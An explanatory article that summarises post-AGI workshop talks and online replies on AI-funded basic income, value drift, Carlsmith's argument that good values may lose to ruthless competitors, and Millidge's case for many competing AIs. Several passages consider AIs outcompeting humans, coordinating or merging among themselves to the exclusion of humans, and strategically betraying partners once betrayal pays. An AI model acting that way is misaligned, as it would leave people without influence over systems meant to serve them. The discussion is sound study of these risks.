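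Another reader asked for the calculation, apparently without getting an answer. Quartz's *AI is coming for our jobs* gives an estimate of $3 trillion a year for a UBI of $10,000, which implies about 300 million recipients, close to the population of the United States. As a rough calculation, paying the same amount to 8.2 billion people would cost $82 trillion a year, or roughly two-thirds of current annual world output.

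A global scheme could pay less in poorer countries. Researchers at the International Labour Organization estimated in 2018 that paying adults the national poverty line, and children half of it, would take 20–30% of GDP in middle- and high-income countries and at least half in low-income countries.

To cover the full $82 trillion with 1% of their yearly income, AI companies would have to earn $8,200 trillion a year, nearly seventy times the world's present output. Growing by 30% a year, the world economy would take about 16 years to become that large. Falling prices would reduce the payment people need, so the commenter could well be right about a world after ASI.

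Douglas replied that his original point had been unclear. He said a UBI funded by AI would require massive taxes, massive growth or both, though people often talk about it as a larger version of existing proposals. He accepted that growth alone might be enough, but said the world would still have to pass through "some fragile craziness". A scheme that governments set up beforehand has to survive that transition, and if they wait until afterwards, the people who need the money may not have much leverage.

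Yelizarova's own writing is closer to the commenter's view than Douglas's summary suggests. In *The Missing Institution*, she answers the complaint that there isn't enough money by arguing that AI could create enormous new wealth and make goods cheaper, so even modest payments might buy a lot. She thinks the harder problem is capturing the wealth, because companies can shift or hide profits and governments would have to coordinate their taxes. She proposes starting with the poorest communities. She also cites a forecast by the accounting firm PwC that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030. Divided equally, that is about $1,900 per person, but PwC expects only $1.7 trillion of it to reach the Global South outside China.

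The headline sum can also overstate the real cost of a UBI. A commenter on *UBI isn't designed for technological unemployment* imagined the United States paying everyone $1 million and taxing everyone $1 million. On paper this costs $300 trillion, but nobody's incentives change and the only real cost is administration. A global UBI would be different because a few companies and countries would have to keep transferring money to everyone else.

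Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, describe the common worry that state support for people would be fragile once their labour has lost most of its value. They think this may be too fatalistic, since nearly every developed country already supports large groups whose labour is not considered very valuable, especially the elderly. The comparison is imperfect because the elderly vote and most taxpayers expect to be old one day. They also compare schemes that would give citizens more control. The state could own shares in companies and pay out the dividends, or give each citizen shares directly. At the extreme, citizens could hold switches that turn off some of the machines, much as workers withhold their labour in a strike.

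### Easy alignment and hard alignment

Douglas called the two camps in the San Diego crowd "strange bedfellows". One thinks alignment is easy and wants to solve what remains, while the other thinks it is hard and hopes for a halt. The workshop deals with the optimists' next problem, and it gives the pessimists an argument that works even on people who think alignment is easy: if nobody can describe a good place for humans after AGI, then building it is a mistake even if it obeys. But the two groups would want different answers, because a convincing plan for sharing wealth would please the optimists and take away one of the pessimists' arguments for stopping.

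Duvenaud's co-author Krueger wears T-shirts reading "Just don't build AGI". Duvenaud himself told 80,000 Hours that delaying much more powerful systems would be good if everyone could agree to it, but he did not think this very feasible. He thought a delay would probably move private projects into government programmes, which he finds frightening, and he judged the result barely better than no delay.

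### Values that change after alignment succeeds

In February 2026 the LessWrong post "What's Your P(WEIRD)?" raised a problem that would begin only after alignment had worked. The title plays on "p(doom)", the probability someone gives to an AI catastrophe. The post described an ASI that faithfully serves human values in a society where technology has made those values easy to change. The ASI affects how people live, which changes what they value, and the ASI then follows the new values. The post compared this to a self-driving car that steers wherever the weathervane on its front points.

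A reader replied that others had already discussed such questions, for example at the post-AGI workshop. The author looked through the summaries of the July 2025 talks and found that the closest was Qiu's, on AI feedback loops that lock in a belief or value, which is the opposite problem. The author then asked which talk to watch instead. The summaries are short, so a speaker may have touched on the subject without the summary mentioning it.

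The reader also found it hard to see why values would keep changing. If people revise their values only to remove inconsistencies, the values should settle once the inconsistencies are gone. The author answered that values often change simply because of fashion, and that human genes currently pull them back. Gene editing could remove that restraint. If a society developed a craze for blue cheese, people could edit themselves to love it and pass the taste on to their children. They could do the same with their moral intuitions about animals or how widely they care about others.

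Duvenaud is more worried about losing present values than about keeping them too long. He told 80,000 Hours that people want value lock-in by definition, at least at an abstract level, because it is unclear how a value is yours if you don't mind it changing. Wiblin objected that locking in the science of the year 1000 would have preserved its errors, and that the same applies to ethics if there are moral facts to discover. Duvenaud accepted this, but doubted that AI successors would care about those facts by default. An ASI that simply follows human values would still need a way to tell moral discoveries from passing changes in taste.

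## Can good values survive competition, and what did readers reply to the talks?

Values can also disappear without anyone changing their mind, if the people who hold them lose out to rivals who don't. Joe Carlsmith discussed this danger in "Can Goodness Compete?", his keynote at the first workshop. He gave a longer version in San Francisco the same month, and the replies on LessWrong and the EA Forum are about that version. Schaeffer missed the first five or ten minutes of the keynote but noted the same main distinctions, so the two talks probably had much the same structure.

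### What alignment leaves open

Like Duvenaud, Carlsmith expects machines to outcompete human workers at almost every job in the long run. Human values could still survive if AI systems earned money and fought wars for people, then handed over the proceeds, much as a security guard works to protect what the parents who hired him value. Carlsmith finds this scenario strange, but he accepts it for the sake of argument to see whether a problem remains.

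Carlsmith thinks one does, because good values may themselves be a disadvantage in competition. AI safety researchers use the term alignment tax for the extra cost of making an AI pursue the intended goals. Even if that cost fell to zero, an AI that won't lie because its owner values honesty could lose to one that will. Carlsmith considers this the clearest way to state the worry that readers of *Gradual Disempowerment* still have when they assume that alignment works. The good things he has in mind include consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure and concern for the weak. In the nightmare version, competition eliminates them all because they are inefficient.

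This differs from an arms race, where everyone gains from an agreement. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will help people make and keep such agreements. He thinks Scott Alexander's essay on destructive competition, "Meditations on Moloch", doesn't adequately separate traps like arms races from cases in which one side has the advantage.

The optimistic view of those cases relies on the strategy-stealing assumption, Christiano's idea that agents with good values can copy any rival's strategy. Suppose someone who wants a happy universe competes with an AI that wants paperclips. Both gather resources in the same way and differ only in what they eventually make with them. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano wrote that the assumption was not really true but close enough to serve as a default. He listed eleven ways it could fail, starting with unsolved alignment.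 In another of these, a group with 1% of the world's resources threatens to destroy everything unless it gets half. The people who hold the other 99% can't copy that threat, because they want the world to survive.

Carlsmith's hardest case is the locusts, agents that want only to turn all resources into more copies of themselves. He imagines them arriving in a galaxy and burning it up to reach the next one 1% faster. Even an AI that only wants to make paperclips wouldn't copy that, because it needs the galaxy for paperclips. No one can bargain the locusts out of it, because they don't see the waste as a loss.

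A small difference in speed could matter a great deal over such distances. If good agents set out 1,000 years before the locusts but travel 1% more slowly, the locusts catch up after 100,000 years and reach everything beyond that point first. The locusts lose this advantage if both sides travel at close to the speed of light, which is roughly what some of Carlsmith's more optimistic acquaintances expect.

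Less exotic rivals could also have an advantage. Some may not care whether their successors share their values, so they can skip the work of making sure. Others may never consider whether their methods cause suffering. People who want to protect fragile biological humans are also vulnerable because their rivals can attack those humans.

To deal with rivals like these, a civilisation would have to stop them from arising or growing too strong. That could mean banning the creation of locusts, or enforcing limits on space settlement, reproduction, technology and military power. Carlsmith finds such measures scary, and compares them to Cronus eating his children to stop them from overthrowing him, as a prophecy had foretold. The controls could lead to totalitarian rule or stagnation. They might also fail, since any agent that starts to value power for its own sake may gain an advantage, and this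 kind of selection happens at many levels at once. He still concludes that the best futures would need substantial constraints on competition, at least from locusts.

He was less certain that a locust world would be worthless. Locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and consciousness may come with any mind that can model itself. He was less hopeful that they would feel pleasure or be kind to the weak. In the question period, he admitted that it was "a little cheat-sy" to pick whichever rival would have the greatest advantage. The argument establishes that some possible set of values could beat good ones, but real competition may never produce agents with those values.

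### How much could locusts take?

One commenter didn't see why competition with locusts would probably burn up most of the galaxies' resources. They thought it about 80% likely that space conflict favours defenders, meaning that whoever reaches resources first can easily keep them. On that estimate, letting locusts do as they please would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation.

The expected share of value lost is (1 − *p*) × *L*, where *p* is the probability that early owners can defend themselves using few resources, and *L* is the share lost if they can't. The commenter's figure is based on an *L* of 100%.

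| Probability that defence is cheap | Expected loss if all value is lost otherwise |
|---|---|
| 95% | 5% |
| 80% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 80% |

Each ten-point drop in the probability that defence succeeds raises the loss by ten points. If locusts would take only half of everything when defence fails, the losses in the table would halve.

The 80% is a guess, which the commenter supported with a short argument about distance. Things in space are far apart and take a lot of resources to reach quickly, so an owner can devote a small fraction of its resources to defence and be fairly safe unless an attacker uses far more. This makes Carlsmith's problem less serious but barely changes his practical conclusion. The commenter agreed that serious precautions would be necessary wherever defence is not strong enough or people are still unsure, and 80% confidence leaves them unsure.

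The number helps in judging how much danger from the precautions is worth accepting. Suppose strict controls would completely remove the threat from locusts but might create a permanent tyranny in which everything of value is lost. The controls are then worth having only if the chance of tyranny is below 20% when the number is 80%, or below 5% when it is 95%.

Several reasons to expect a larger loss also came up in the discussion. One is that the most efficient structures in space may be easy targets, because they would be too big to dodge an attack in time. Owners who want to be safe would then have to build less efficient ones, and would lose that efficiency even if nobody attacked.

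Vacuum decay would be worse. It is a hypothetical process in which empty space drops to a lower energy state and the change spreads at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. If agents can trigger it, a group with very few resources could ruin the universe for everyone, and preventing that would require policing everywhere. One participant, relying on reports from well-informed people, put the chance that agents could do this at around 40%. Another reader found it contradictory to believe that and still say that space conflict favours defenders. The reply was that this description covered only conflicts over resources, and triggering vacuum decay wouldn't gain anyone resources. That resolves the question of wording, but the risk still adds to the expected loss, which would rise from 20% to 28% if there were a one in ten chance of someone destroying everything this way.

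There could also be a race to launch space probes, which would favour those who don't stop to reflect and make it harder to put precautions in place everywhere. If defence were easy, the race would be more intense, because whoever arrived first could keep what they found. Carlsmith's locusts have an advantage because they reach unclaimed galaxies sooner, and strong defences don't help anyone who has not arrived yet. The 80% figure is therefore a better reply to the fear of invasion than to his original example.

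Another reader pointed out that defences protect bad owners as well as good ones. If a distant settlement began to cause suffering on a vast scale, nobody could fight a just war to stop it. This reader wanted good government in place before anyone expands into space. They thought it was achievable because a few thousand years of failed attempts is not a long time. Another commenter, who was more sympathetic to locusts than most, was not persuaded that all value disappears unless people freeze human values forever.

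### Millidge's case for competition

One reply to Carlsmith distinguished two things people call values: strategies by which an animal or a culture survives, and goals that need not relate to survival, such as making paperclips. Carlsmith was mostly worried about the second kind. Beren Millidge, speaking at the second workshop in San Diego, argued that human values largely began as survival strategies.

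He contrasted AI "monotheism", in which one system gains all the power and everything depends on its alignment, with AI "polytheism", in which perhaps trillions of systems compete and none wins outright. The usual fear about polytheism, from Alexander's essay, is that Malthusian competition would strip the AIs of the values their makers gave them and turn them all into identical power maximisers.

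Millidge answered with the example of plankton. They compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no super-plankton has replaced the rest. An organism that uses energy on one ability has less for others, and each new species creates openings for more. A species that becomes very common also puts pressure on all the others to evolve ways of countering it, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. This is evidence that competition preserves variety, but plankton presumably don't have values, as Millidge acknowledged.

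Millidge argued that competition favoured affection and kindness in human evolution, because a group whose members cooperate is much stronger than individuals who fight each other. In his account, anger leads people to punish cheats, and envy leads them to resist dangerous gaps in power. Many animals have similar drives, which human societies developed into ideas such as duty and justice and teach to each new generation. He thought a society of AIs might invent something similar.

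Whether good values survive competition depends on circumstances. In a simple game, two traders each gain 3 from an honest deal. A trader who cheats gains 5 once, but only 1 from every later deal, because the other no longer trusts them. If *d* is the chance that each deal will be followed by another, honesty is worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total and cheating is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Honesty is worth at least as much as cheating when *d* is at least one half, so traders have a selfish reason to be honest only if they are likely enough to deal with each other again.

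Millidge named six conditions under which he would expect recognisable values to evolve, and doubted that AIs would meet all of them.

| Condition | Why it matters | How AIs might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | A coalition can restrain any one member | One system may outgrow all the others together |
| Gains from cooperation | Trade leaves both sides better off | Systems with a single fixed goal may have little to trade |
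| A need to prevent cheating | Many human values exist for this purpose | AIs that can read each other's thoughts may not need them |
| Memory and reputation | Cheats lose future partners | AIs may well remember better than humans |
| Good communication | Large groups can negotiate | AIs could share internal states directly |
| Limited computing power | Agents follow general rules such as "thou shalt not steal" | AIs may work out each time whether stealing pays |

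In some of these rows, AIs would cooperate better than humans do. Ancient empires stayed small partly because a pharaoh had to trust generals who wanted his throne, whereas an AI could send a copy of itself. Millidge suggested that groups of AIs might even merge into far larger minds, as single cells once combined into animals. These minds would get the equivalent of cancer whenever a member started reproducing for its own benefit. He accepted that merging could lead back to a single all-powerful mind, but hoped that its values would at least have to appeal to the minds that joined it.

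Millidge said he had no really good answers about what humans should do in a world of many AIs. His preliminary advice was to align as many as possible, even if imperfectly and to somewhat different values, so that the majority would band together against the occasional rogue. Christiano similarly argued that human coalitions don't always need to copy a dangerous minority's strategy, because they can stop the minority instead. Such a coalition could also work against locusts if it acts while they are still few. Millidge also wanted direct links between brains and computers, so that people could take part in the AIs' society.

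### Would machine cooperation be worth having?

Several LessWrong commenters thought Millidge expected too much convergence. One argued that human drives are largely arbitrary, since evolution could have found other ways to get humans to reproduce. In this commenter's view, it could have produced tool-using omnivores whose social instincts differ from ours as much as a crab's leg differs from a mouse's. A second agreed that affection and curiosity are useful but doubted that an AI would need a recognisable version of either.

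The animal evidence doesn't settle this. Pets that show affection are mostly mammals, so they may resemble humans because of shared ancestry rather than because competition leads everywhere to the same result. Ants, which are much more distant relatives, cooperate very well, but few people would call their cooperation friendship.

Others asked whom the cooperation would include. One commenter liked the idea of AI polytheism but suspected "a sleight of hand" in calling its products human values. The commenter said machines might trust each other, form coalitions and even play without including humans, or without being conscious enough to enjoy any of it. They compared the machines to corporations, which have reputations and keep agreements, although a world of only corporations would be a dead one. Another reader brought up what humans have done to other species. Competition produced kindness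 among humans of similar power, and Millidge himself made roughly equal power a condition, which humans would probably fail to meet in a world of far more capable AIs.

In a further comment, a reader challenged the contrast between one AI and many. If AIs coordinate well enough, humans may experience them as a single agent, just as an animal that wanders into a town meets what looks like one organised response. People would then have no rival AIs to ally with.

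The most detailed criticism concerned the difference between caring about a friend for the friend's own sake and behaving like a friend because it helps with some other goal. Millidge had suggested that AIs with enough computing power might calculate the best time to betray a partner and never need general rules. The commenter replied that this takes no special intelligence, since ordinary people drop habits as soon as they stop being useful, for example when they switch to a better appointment calendar or change how they walk in high heels. In the game above, a merely strategic trader would start cheating once the chance of another deal fell below one half, and a trader who stayed honest a little longer out of habit would be no more of a friend.

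This is a serious objection because the two kinds of cooperation look the same until one side can gain by betraying the other. Competition apparently did lead to real friendship in human evolution, so the objection doesn't prove that it never can. But humans evolved their drives before they could reason about strategy, and a capable AI might be able to do that from the start.

The same commenter argued that no natural force systematically produces goodness. Millidge had told the workshop that slack, meaning enough spare resources to escape competition for a while, mostly leads to random drift. The commenter agreed about slack but felt much the same about competition. Millidge mostly agreed, replying that competition "can produce goodness", and did so in human evolution, but does not always. He still thought cooperation might be a common outcome, though it need not involve humans or end in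 values people would consider good.

That concession brings him closer to Carlsmith. If competition produces good values only under the right conditions, someone may have to maintain those conditions. Keeping power roughly equal, for example, means preventing anyone from getting too far ahead, which limits competition.

### Competition between states

Two short talks at the first workshop dealt with a less remote version of the problem. Morgan MacInnes argued, based on joint work with Allan Dafoe, that competition between states can erode welfare. The Schwartz Reisman Institute reports that he drew parallels with historical episodes. According to Schaeffer's notes, he called this kind of selection "bad evolution" and listed it with bad technology and bad actors as ways AI could lead to a bad future.

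Liam Patell replied to MacInnes, using evolutionary game theory to argue that two competing states can maintain welfare in equilibrium. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* calls this a direct rebuttal, but both speakers could be right. MacInnes claimed only that competition sometimes erodes welfare, and states may not reach a good equilibrium even if one exists.

The number of states could matter because more states means more chances for one to cut welfare to gain an edge, though this may not be the reason in Patell's model. Suppose each state independently has a 10% chance per generation of doing so. The chance that at least one does is 19% with two states and 65% with ten. Once one does, the others have to follow or find some way to resist.

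Schaeffer wasn't sure whether MacInnes's talk was trivial or wrong, and that doubt also partly applies to the argument about locusts, because under strong enough competition the most competitive agents win more or less by definition. The commenter's 80% figure is questionable, but it is at least a specific assumption that critics can attack.
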